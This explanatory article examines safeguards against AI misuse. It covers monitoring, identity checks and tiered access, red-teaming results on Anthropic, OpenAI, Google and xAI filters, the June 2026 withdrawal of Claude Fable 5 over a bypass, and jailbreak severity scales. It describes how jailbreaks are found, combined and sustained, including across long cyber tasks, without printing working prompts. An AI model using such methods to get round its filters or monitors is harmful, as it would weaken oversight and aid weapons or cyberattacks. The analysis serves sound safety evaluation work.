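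Suppose a slower, offline review clears 99% of the 5,000 harmless flags in the base-rate example and keeps the harmful one. About 50 false flags then remain for each real one, which is few enough for people to examine but far too many for automatic bans. Offline review can't take back an answer that a user has already read. It works best against the long projects that Anthropic expects, where the company can still close the account before the attacker has everything he needs.

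One reason for identity checks is that a banned user could otherwise open another account the next day. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* reports that Anthropic requires a physical government ID and a live selfie for certain features. An outside company, Persona, handles the check, and Anthropic can ban accounts that fail it. People can steal or borrow IDs, but the check still makes it harder to return after each ban.

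*Know Your Scientist* (2026) compares this arrangement with banks' rules against money laundering. A bank verifies a customer's identity, then watches the account for suspicious patterns. The proposal likewise combines verification through research institutions with screening of the model's answers and of users' behaviour over time. It uses both because an identity check can't detect a verified researcher who gradually turns to misuse, and monitoring alone may not reveal who is responsible.

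Information about a user can also reduce over-blocking. Anthropic says it uses "account trust signals" to make Opus 5's filters block fewer legitimate requests. Two people could ask the same question and be treated differently because of their accounts. This makes sense statistically, since a hospital's long-standing account is less likely to belong to an attacker than a new account is, but it puts new users and people who value anonymity at a disadvantage.

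Monitoring requires the AI developer to keep records. Anthropic introduced mandatory 30-day retention of all traffic with Fable 5, which ended the option of zero data retention that many businesses rely on. Forrester warned that data kept for safety monitoring might also become visible to governments. The records can be sensitive even if every user is honest, because a company that asks a model to test its defences, for instance, leaves a description of its weaknesses.

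A month of records may still be too short to reveal an attacker who works slowly. If he spreads his questions over three months, the company will have deleted the first ones before he asks the last, unless it keeps suspicious conversations longer. Keeping all conversations longer would help, but it would further reduce all other users' privacy.

Approved security researchers also give up some privacy in exchange for exemptions. Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards* says that customers of Cursor, a coding tool that offers Anthropic's models, cannot have zero data retention or use the tool's Privacy Mode when they use a model with the cyber filters lifted. Anthropic's programme also requires, by default, that people be able to review what the automated monitors flag. Anthropic says it requires data retention to help monitor and limit cyber misuse.

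Anthropic has begun to loosen the retention rule. Its *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* describes a system that keeps the data in cloud storage the customer controls while automated monitors check it for misuse. The company planned to introduce this in phases in autumn 2026, and allowed eligible customers to use Fable 5.1 with zero data retention in the meantime. If the system works, businesses will no longer have to give Anthropic a month of stored conversations, though they will still have to let its software scan them.

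### Whether vetting favours large institutions

The rules for the higher tiers suit organisations that already have compliance departments. To get Red Team Access, a company's own testing team can show a recognised security certificate, a recent annual report or a bug bounty programme that has run for at least a year. OpenAI asks applicants to its biology programme to have someone who leads the response to insider threats, and its older special access programme was open only to select institutions with service agreements. A biologist working alone can't meet such conditions, even if she is capable and her project is harmless.

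Early membership also seems to favour large firms. VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* names Bank of America, BlackRock, BNY, Citi and Cisco among the participants in OpenAI's cyber programme. There is a good case for helping large firms first, because many people depend on their systems. But small software projects also have flaws to fix, and attackers may use those projects to break into the large firms.

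The developers reply that individuals can get access too. Anthropic lets independent researchers, volunteers who maintain free software and people who hunt bugs for rewards apply for Defense Access, and aims to answer within two days. OpenAI accepts individuals for Daybreak Blue and says that buying its services doesn't guarantee approval. Anthropic also has a separate route to Red Team Access for small testing firms, which need a business registration at least a year old, public information about their services, two certified testers and evidence of recent work.

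This answer is reasonable for defensive security, where a lone researcher can now get most of what she needs, but much less convincing for biology. *Know Your Scientist* defends relying on institutions because they already vet researchers through hiring, training and biosafety review, so developers don't need to build a new bureaucracy. Developers can also hold an institution responsible, and a fake laboratory is harder to create than a fake person. These are real advantages, but they come from what institutions can prove and are little help in judging whether an unaffiliated scientist is dangerous.

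Affiliation is also an imperfect test of intent. The work Anthropic said it had blocked in September 2026 was by scientists, although the company's claims met some scepticism (The Korea Times, *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program*, 2026). If the claims are right, vetting that checks only for a university affiliation would miss the people best able to use a model's help. This is a reason to keep monitoring approved laboratories, and it slightly weakens the case for excluding everyone without a laboratory.

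Anthropic also has a stake in who gets access. It has built a laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area and wants to develop treatments for rare diseases. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reported results from Mythos and Opus models while the company still blocked life science research in its most capable public model. Anthropic says it concentrates on needs the drug industry would not address, which reduces the conflict. But it still decides which outside scientists may use a tool its own researchers already have. An independent appeals body would make those decisions easier to trust.

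## How are filters red-teamed, and what have the tests found?

Anyone without trusted access faces the filter, including people who mean harm, and developers use red-teaming to find out how well it holds up.

One working jailbreak proves that a filter has a weakness, but a failed red-teaming attempt shows only that those testers didn't find one with the access and time they had. The conditions of a test therefore matter about as much as its result.

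### The parts of a test

Cunningham and colleagues tested Anthropic's filters through a bounty programme that paid outsiders for successful attacks. Participants could send prompts to the protected model from their own programs. They looked for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all eight of the programme's questions about CBRN weapons, and reported how many hours they had spent.

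The top reward was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the test. Rewards affect what a test can find, because a participant who earns well from a partial jailbreak has little reason to spend another month on a universal one. For their two most recent filters, the researchers cut the rewards for attacks that answered few questions and raised those for universal attacks.

Nobody can safely check an answer about a nerve agent by following it, so the researchers compare it with the answer a model without safeguards gives to the same question. A language model turns the unprotected model's answers into a rubric, a list of key pieces of information, and then checks how many of them an attacker's answer contains. An answer passes if it scores at least half as well as the unprotected model's. The researchers count an attack as a high-risk bypass if it gets passing answers to more than five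 of the eight questions.

This method measures how much relevant detail an answer contains, not whether the detail is correct. If the unprotected model is wrong about a step, the rubric may well contain the same mistake.

For the two most recent filters, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones with their rubrics, which showed what a good answer looked like. The researchers found that this improved the submissions. A real attacker has no rubric, but he can choose his own questions and has no deadline.

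Testers also need to attack the whole product, not just the classifier. During development, Anthropic found that ordinary software bugs could work as jailbreaks. Even a perfect classifier can't screen exchanges that skip it because of a faulty connection.

### The first results, in 2025

Sharma and colleagues first invited independent jailbreakers to attack a prototype for two months. They gave them ten forbidden questions and offered a reward of up to $15,000. They counted 183 people as active because each had sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. These people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none of them found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten questions.

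The prototype also refused too many harmless requests and cost a lot to run, so its success against human attackers is weaker evidence that a filter customers would tolerate could stop them. Anthropic then built a more practical version, which caused the small rise in refusals described earlier. The researchers tested it automatically with 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, including many of the most effective attacks then known and some designed to get past classifiers. The classifiers cut the share of prompts that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%.

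That is a large improvement, but it was measured with stored prompts, and a person whose prompt is blocked can reword it and try again.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a demonstration of its filter to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. 339 visitors answered at least one question, and together they spent roughly 3,700 hours trying. No one got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak. It called another case borderline because the participant had to supply parts of the answer himself.

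The unbroken prototype and the broken demonstration could have had equally strong filters. If people find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, a test of 3,000 hours will find none about 44% of the time.

Two features of the demonstration helped the attackers. They learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to test it in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged all week. In normal operation, the company could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered the classifiers and retrain the filter against any attacks their users had found.

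### Counting bypasses in the newer filters

Cunningham and colleagues red-teamed the older design again, along with three successors. Some filters received far more attacks than others, so the team compared high-risk bypasses per thousand queries. The last column of the table counts the jailbreaks that got passing answers to all eight questions.

| Filter | Queries | High-risk bypasses | Bypasses per thousand queries | Universal jailbreaks |
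|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 |
| Probe, followed by probe and classifier combined (production filter) | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 |

Testers found one bypass of the production filter in roughly 1,700 hours of attacks. Its measured bypass rate is about a quarter of the oldest filter's, but with only one bypass, the true rate could be much higher or lower.

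The Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare and independent events, shows how wide. If the expected number of bypasses in the test is λ, the chance of seeing none is e^−λ and the chance of seeing exactly one is λe^−λ. The 95% interval runs from the λ at which one or more bypasses would turn up only 2.5% of the time to the λ at which one or none would:

1 − e^−λ = 0.025 gives λ ≈ 0.025

e^−λ(1 + λ) = 0.025 gives λ ≈ 5.57

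Dividing by 198 thousand queries gives a range of about 0.0001 to 0.028 bypasses per thousand queries, which includes the oldest filter's rate of 0.019. A filter with that rate would average 3.7 bypasses in a test of this length, and would have one or none about 12% of the time.

There is somewhat better evidence that the newer designs as a group improve on the old one. Together the three had 8 high-risk bypasses in 993,000 queries, less than half the old design's rate. If all the filters were equally strong, a gap at least this large in the newer filters' favour would arise by chance between 4% and 5% of the time.

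That calculation doesn't account for differences between the tests. The filters protected different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed after the second test. Most of the known changes should have made the later tests harder for the filters to pass, so they don't explain the lower rates. Counting queries also measures effort poorly, because one carefully planned prompt counts the same as one of a thousand automated variations.

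The time needed to find a jailbreak hasn't risen steadily either. The four universal jailbreaks of the oldest filter took an average of 27 hours to find, and the one that beat the exchange classifier took 100. The production filter's single high-risk bypass took 30. Cunningham and colleagues point out that no other filter's fastest high-risk bypass took that long. This is weak evidence that the production filter is stronger, because the fastest of 13 attacks will usually be quicker than a single attack, even if the filters are equally good.

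The table also leaves out the strongest attackers. Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. The zero in the cascade's row therefore counts only what bounty hunters found. The researchers don't report how the production filter fared against the same experts, so its zero may not hold against them either.

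### How much ability survives a jailbreak

A jailbreak often makes the model perform worse, because the model has to handle the attacker's disguise as well as solve the problem.

Cunningham and colleagues tested how two attacks that had beaten the oldest filter design affected Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model normally got 74.2% right, but it got 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other.

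Each question has four choices, so guessing would score about 25%. The milder jailbreak left the model with about half of its advantage over guessing, and the more damaging one left it with about 15% of that advantage. Someone using the more damaging jailbreak to plan a weapon would get many wrong answers and could not easily tell which ones were wrong.

However, developers can't count on this effect. The difference between the two attacks suggests that a patient attacker could find one that does less damage, as Cunningham and colleagues warn. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) cites newer research in which the loss disappears as models become more capable. A stronger model may be able to handle the disguise and the problem together.

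A jailbreak can pass the rubric and still be of limited use in a laboratory. An answer needs only half the unprotected model's detail to pass, and a detailed answer can be inaccurate. An attack can also make the model less accurate, and one cut Opus 4's score on the science test by more than half.

### What British government testers found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with about 100 staff, has attacked models from most of the leading companies. It reports its findings to the developer and often helps fix the flaws. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who leads AISI's red team, says the team looks for jailbreaks that keep working throughout a harmful project with many exchanges.

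In that talk, Davies reported that the time his team needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. The team had still broken every system it tested. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports the same pattern, and large differences between systems, in an AISI review of two years' work.

A 42-fold increase is real progress, though seven hours is still only one working day for an expert. The filters are mainly meant to stop novices who have a science degree but no experience of breaking AI systems. They might need far longer to find a jailbreak, or never find one, but they could still use one that somebody else shares.

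Davies also found that differences in general ability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). He credits the gains in resistance to engineering work on safeguards.

AISI has continued to succeed against more recent models. According to a 2026 New York Times article carried by The Indian Express, the team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model, and had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Claude and Gemini.

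Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them, and it also worked when the model carried out a task over many steps. OpenAI expects its cyber safeguards to hinder attackers because, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, and the effort required rises rapidly if each one needs a new jailbreak. A jailbreak that lasts through the whole task removes that added effort.

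OpenAI put much more effort into testing GPT-5.6. It reports using the equivalent of over 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on one A100, an older Nvidia processor, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It also reports that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the family, block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on previous models.

AISI nevertheless found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours, according to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an article about OpenAI's system card by the security vendor Penligent. These jailbreaks worked for long tasks such as finding software flaws, and they did not appear to lower the model's scores on public tests of hacking ability. The loss of ability that Cunningham and colleagues measured in an older model may therefore offer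 little protection against cyberattacks.

OpenAI says it reproduced and fixed the attacks that AISI reported. This is only partly reassuring, because each later round found something new after OpenAI had had a chance to fix the earlier problems. The final round probably didn't find the last universal jailbreak. The result also suggests that human experts are still needed after a huge automated search, although outsiders can't tell how many other jailbreaks the search had already eliminated.

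In an early biology test, OpenAI wrote six tasks based on possible novel biological threats and had red-teamers attempt them. The safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts. If the misses were random, someone who needed dozens of answers would almost certainly trigger the filter at least once. A universal jailbreak is dangerous because the same method gets many prompts past the filter.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four companies

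Each of these tests covered one company's safeguards and used its own questions and pass mark. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report published by the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them across models.

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research non-profit in California, published a comparison that used the same attacks on every model. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. They adapted the techniques instead of copying them, because developers tend to block attacks that have circulated widely. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together.

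The researchers used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half the requests asked for technical details with little legitimate use, and half stated a harmful aim openly. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per area. If an attack succeeded on at least half of these, they tested it on 24 more requests, and they ran the attacks that passed this second round on the full set. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one area.

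| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal in at least one area. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the cost of finding a jailbreak for Grok fell to $24 for cyber alone. The researchers also tested two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found no universal jailbreaks for either.

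The dollar figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. Anyone else would have to build the tools first, so the figures are more useful for ranking models than for estimating what an attack would cost. The ranking looks solid, because the gap between hundreds of successes and none is far too large to be sampling error.

#### What a score of zero leaves open

Even if 1,000 attempts all fail, the true success rate could be up to about 0.3%. At that rate, about 300,000 of the more than 100 million possible combinations would work. FAR.AI can therefore give only a minimum cost for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

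The automated graders also missed many successful attacks. Timm and colleagues compared the graders' verdicts with human judgements of 600 answers. The graders counted only 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, but they missed 23.6% of attacks that had worked. In biology, they missed about a third.

Missed successes could lower the count of universal jailbreaks considerably, because a jailbreak must work on 75% of requests to qualify. If the graders miss 23.6% of successes evenly, a jailbreak that works on 90% of requests will be graded as working on only 69%. At biology's error rate, even a jailbreak that always worked would average about 67%. The errors can't be spread quite so evenly in practice, since ten of the expert-guided attacks still counted as universal for biology on the older Grok 4.3. None did on Grok 4.5. Because the graders miss so many successes, this is only modest evidence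 that xAI fixed the problem in biology, and Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3 overall in the other areas.

Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that the results weren't a comprehensive assessment of Gemini, because jailbreaks differ in severity. He has a point, since FAR.AI's graders checked whether an answer was specific and relevant, not whether it was accurate or would help someone cause harm. But that limitation applies to every model in the comparison and doesn't explain why the same attacks failed completely against two of them.

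#### A minimum standard

FAR.AI turned the test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer must deploy reasonable, up-to-date safeguards so that no known or easily discovered version of these attacks reliably yields usable help with weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues recommend several layers of defence, including classifiers on prompts and answers, probes on the model's activations and checks on its hidden reasoning.

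The test is deliberately easy to pass, so passing it doesn't show that a model is secure. It is useful for finding negligence, because a developer whose model fails has left out defences that its competitors already use and describe in public. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both failed.

### Why a model can pass one test and fail another

AISI found universal jailbreaks for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but FAR.AI found none, mainly because it used fixed attacks. Its researchers wrote each attack in advance and never changed it in response to the model's replies. AISI's experts can see what the filter blocks, adjust the attack and try again for hours, with help from software. FAR.AI left such adaptive methods out of its first standard because they are expensive to run on many models, but Timm and colleagues say they can be particularly effective against the best-defended systems.

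The tests also differed in scope and timing. FAR.AI tested only ordinary chat, with at most a scripted follow-up, while AISI also tested the models on longer cyber tasks. For GPT-5.6, AISI attacked pre-release versions, and OpenAI then fixed the jailbreaks it knew about. FAR.AI tested the public model in the week of 13 July, after those fixes.

FAR.AI's search therefore resembles an attacker who collects and combines known tricks without much skill, while AISI's resembles a specialist who invents new ones. A novice seeking help with a weapon is closer to the first kind of attacker, so the clean results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are quite reassuring, even though an expert could probably get through. They are less reassuring if experts publish or sell what they find.

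Outsiders also see only part of the evidence. AISI keeps much of its research private. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe non-disclosure agreements that keep researchers from publishing jailbreaks, and say companies have a reason to play down what researchers report. Testing a model for harmful answers can break its usage rules, so some people may not report what they find. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers before release, so he knows these arrangements well and has an interest in changing them. If he and Barton-Cooper are right, the absence of published jailbreaks for a model is weak evidence that none exist.

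### Longer attacks

In December 2026, Gray Swan, a safety company that had earlier red-teamed a prototype of Anthropic's filter, launched a public tracker covering 17 tests of AI models. iAfrica reports that the tracker shows safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakening under sustained pressure, but gives no figures.

Most of the figures in that account concern other problems. One is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for somebody else. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on the prompt injection test, failing in 2.3% of cases within 15 attacks. This doesn't show that Google has fixed the weaknesses FAR.AI found in Gemini 3.1 Pro, because resisting hidden instructions is a different task from refusing a user who wants to misuse the model.

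The finding about sustained pressure fits the earlier tests. In Anthropic's public demonstration, the filter held for five days and then failed, and AISI's successes took hours of persistent work. A short test will therefore make a filter look stronger than it is. Persistence is also risky for a real attacker, since someone who needs thousands of prompts will have many requests blocked, which could get his account closed. Authorised red-teamers seldom face that risk, so their tests measure the filter more than the monitoring behind it.

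## How serious must a bypass be before a model is withdrawn?

Experts with enough time have got past nearly every filter they have attacked, so a developer has to decide which bypasses are serious enough to justify taking a model offline. In June 2026 Anthropic and the American government disagreed about a bypass of Claude Fable 5 and had no common standard for judging how serious it was. The public lost access to the model for almost three weeks.

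### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners for defensive security work. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection.

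On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way past the safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. According to Politico's account, relayed in Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback.

Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without explaining it, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

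At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Users had lost Fable by about 10 p.m. Partners who were using Mythos 5 to defend their systems also lost access.

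According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. The public regained access to Fable on 1 July, after 19 days without it.

### What the bypass produced

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published on the evening of the shutdown, Anthropic said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. It added that the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a bypass.

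Anthropic's account on 30 June was slightly less reassuring, because it said that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result, but outsiders with Amazon's report could repeat them fairly easily.

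Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained. In her view, the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking the model what any defender would ask, which is its intended use.

The filter was meant to block even such an ordinary request because Anthropic builds in what it calls a safety margin. It deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attack they score a little too low is still blocked. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A bypass can therefore defeat the filter and still reach only material that would have been safe to release.

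Anthropic distinguishes these minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and from universal ones. It classified every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor.

The exploit code makes that harder to accept without reservation. In July Anthropic published a list of what Fable's cyber classifiers should block. It classes exploit development as "high-risk", meaning that it is part of a security tester's normal work but too dangerous to offer to unknown users. The safety margin mostly covers lower-risk requests, such as looking for vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. One of Amazon's results therefore seems to go beyond the margin and into what the filter was meant to block, although the code was of little value to an attacker.

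The argument from weaker models also has a gap. It shows that Amazon's examples gave no uplift, but an attacker could try the same technique on other code. Anthropic wants Fable to find flaws that other models can find and to refuse to find those that only a Mythos-class model can. Both tasks can begin with the same request to check a piece of software, and neither the user nor the filter can predict how hard the flaws will be to find. To rule out a serious bypass, somebody would have to try the technique on software with very obscure flaws and see whether Fable finds them. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it hasn't described such a test.

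### Why officials wanted the model offline

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote the next day that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware reports that Sacks said the administration had acted reluctantly and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic patched the jailbreak. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic, instead of dismissing the problem as isolated, had moved to fix it or pause access.

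Anthropic clearly didn't withdraw Fable voluntarily, but it's less clear whether it refused to fix the flaw. If its account of the 1 p.m. call is right, it had few details and only 90 minutes, which is too little time to retrain and test a classifier. It might have been able to block all security-related requests for a few days while it worked on a better fix, much as it was already doing with biology. That would have annoyed programmers but kept the model available for everything else.

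The officials were also considering how capable the model was. One of them told Axios that the administration didn't regard other companies' models as national security threats, because those models did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. On this view, the danger of the underlying model matters most, since any bypass might give access to all of its capabilities. Anthropic was judging what the bypass had actually exposed. Both concerns are reasonable, and the two sides could have agreed on every fact in Amazon's report and still reached different decisions.

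Trust had also broken down before the launch. According to The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for early access to Mythos, then learned that about 50 more already had it. They suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. Two unnamed officials said the administration then began considering export controls. A person close to Anthropic replied that the company had not withheld any partner's name and had first heard of the threat of export controls on the day of the shutdown.

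If the officials' account is right, the June case is a poor guide to how serious a bypass has to be. The government's conditions for lifting the controls included a full list of everyone who had received Mythos, which is unrelated to Fable's filter. The same bypass in a model from a company that officials trusted might have led only to a phone call and a patch.

Anthropic's main objection was to the precedent. It argued that every filter in the industry has narrow jailbreaks, so recalling a model over one would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The record of red-teaming supports the claim that narrow jailbreaks are universal. But a recall would halt all new deployments only if governments treated every narrow jailbreak alike, and some are serious. A narrow jailbreak could, for example, let people reliably find unknown flaws in banking software. A developer that wants officials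 to ignore trivial jailbreaks therefore has to give them a way to recognise serious ones.

### Anthropic's severity scale

Software security has had such a method for years. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System gives each flaw a severity score, so that companies know which ones to patch first. Anthropic began drafting an equivalent for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and Anthropic published an early version in July 2026 as the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It rates each jailbreak from CJS-0 ("Informational") to CJS-4 ("Critical"), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The rating depends on four scores:

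- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has. The highest score, 4, goes to output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. Output that is often wrong scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to tell which parts to use.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
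- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little work and skill in prompting it takes to turn the technique into an attack, for someone who already knows the technique.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can learn the technique. A public one gets the full score, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential, can score 0.

The rater adds the scores to get a provisional level, which they may then raise but not lower. Reasons to raise it include a single output that is severe by itself, a weakness that will take a long time to repair, and the possibility of combining the jailbreak with another. A jailbreak can also become more severe without any change to the model, because its discoverability score rises if somebody posts it online.

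The scale covers only cyberattacks and would need changes before it could be used for biology. A jailbreak scores high on capability gain if it helps experts and lower if it helps novices, who were the original worry in biology.

### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* calls it "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's draft, though no one has confirmed that Anthropic shaped it. The framework also covers only cyber jailbreaks.

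It scores four components of a jailbreak from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. The combined rating ranges from low to critical. A jailbreak scores 3 for capability gain if it makes the model about as capable at cyberattacks as it would be with no safeguards. It scores 3 for scope if the same technique works, without redesign, in at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack.

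The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum also plans to try the framework on different jailbreaks. That trial matters because two raters could easily disagree about, for example, whether a novice could use a technique, and a common scale is of little use if companies score the same jailbreak differently.

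### Scoring one bypass on both

Suppose somebody posts a prompt online that gets a model to help with every kind of cyberattack. The prompt works the first time, even for a novice, and the model then finishes the task without further help. But everything the model produces is freely available elsewhere. It finds only the flaws that free scanners find, and writes only malware that anyone can download.

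| Component | The invented bypass | Anthropic's scale | Forum's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond free tools | 0, so scoring stops | 0 |
| Breadth or scope | Every kind of cyberattack | Not scored | 3 |
| Ease of use in an attack | A novice can use it at once | Not scored | 3 |
| Ease of discovery | Already public | Not scored | 3 |
| Result | | CJS-0 | 9 of 12 points, but zero gain caps the rating |

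Adding the scores would rank the harmless public prompt above a more dangerous jailbreak. The prompt would total 9, while a secret technique that unlocked a model's full hacking ability might total only 6, with 3 for capability gain and 1 for each other factor. Anthropic avoids this by ending the calculation when the gain is zero. The Forum uses the gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the final rating, so the other scores can't raise the rating of a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new.

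Now suppose the same prompt, with identical wording, also gets the model to find serious flaws that no other tool can find. The first score goes from zero to its maximum, the other three stay high, and the bypass ranks at or near the top of both scales.

The gain also depends on the date. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that revealed it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious, but one that reveals it today scores zero because every scanner detects it. A competitor can also lower the severity of everyone else's jailbreaks by releasing an equally capable model with weaker filters, because the Forum's baseline includes other models with fewer safeguards.

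If Anthropic's tests of Amazon's examples were right, the June bypass had zero capability gain and would have been rated CJS-0. The scale therefore settles the dispute in favour of Anthropic, which proposed it. That doesn't make the rule wrong, since a jailbreak that adds no capability does little harm. But the score depends heavily on what the person who found the jailbreak tried to do with it. A researcher who demonstrates a technique on an easy target, perhaps to avoid producing anything dangerous, could get a zero even if the technique would also have worked on a hard one. Raters should try harder targets before accepting a zero, and they will need access to the unfiltered model to know what a full bypass would look like.

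The scales also don't specify what should follow from a rating. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic promised in its June announcement to begin "preliminary mitigations" immediately. It didn't say at what level it would take a model offline. A government could accept every score and still want a model withdrawn at CJS-2, even if the developer would keep it running at CJS-3.

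### How quickly can a developer repair a filter?

Withdrawal makes more sense if a repair will take months than if it will take a day. The standard approach is rapid repair, in which the developer has a language model write many variations of a reported jailbreak, keeping the basic trick but changing the wording and the forbidden question. The developer adds these and some harmless examples to the classifier's training set, retrains the classifier, and checks that it blocks the attack without blocking too many other requests.

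In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues' best method, given just one example of each type of jailbreak, cut the success rate of similar attacks more than 240-fold. Against attacks that differed more from the examples, the reduction was more than 15-fold. For an attack that worked 48% of the time, those reductions would bring the success rate below 0.2% and 3.2%, respectively. The second figure is the better guide to real use, because an attacker will change a prompt that stops working.

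The clearest evidence of how quickly such repairs can be made is Fable's return. Anthropic had reviewed what it took to be Amazon's report by 12 June, and it announced on 30 June that it had trained a new classifier, so the repair took at most 18 days. It may have taken much less, because Anthropic also had to satisfy the government before relaunching. This fits the company's stated aim of days to weeks, but it is only one case, and Anthropic had a strong reason to hurry because its best model was offline.

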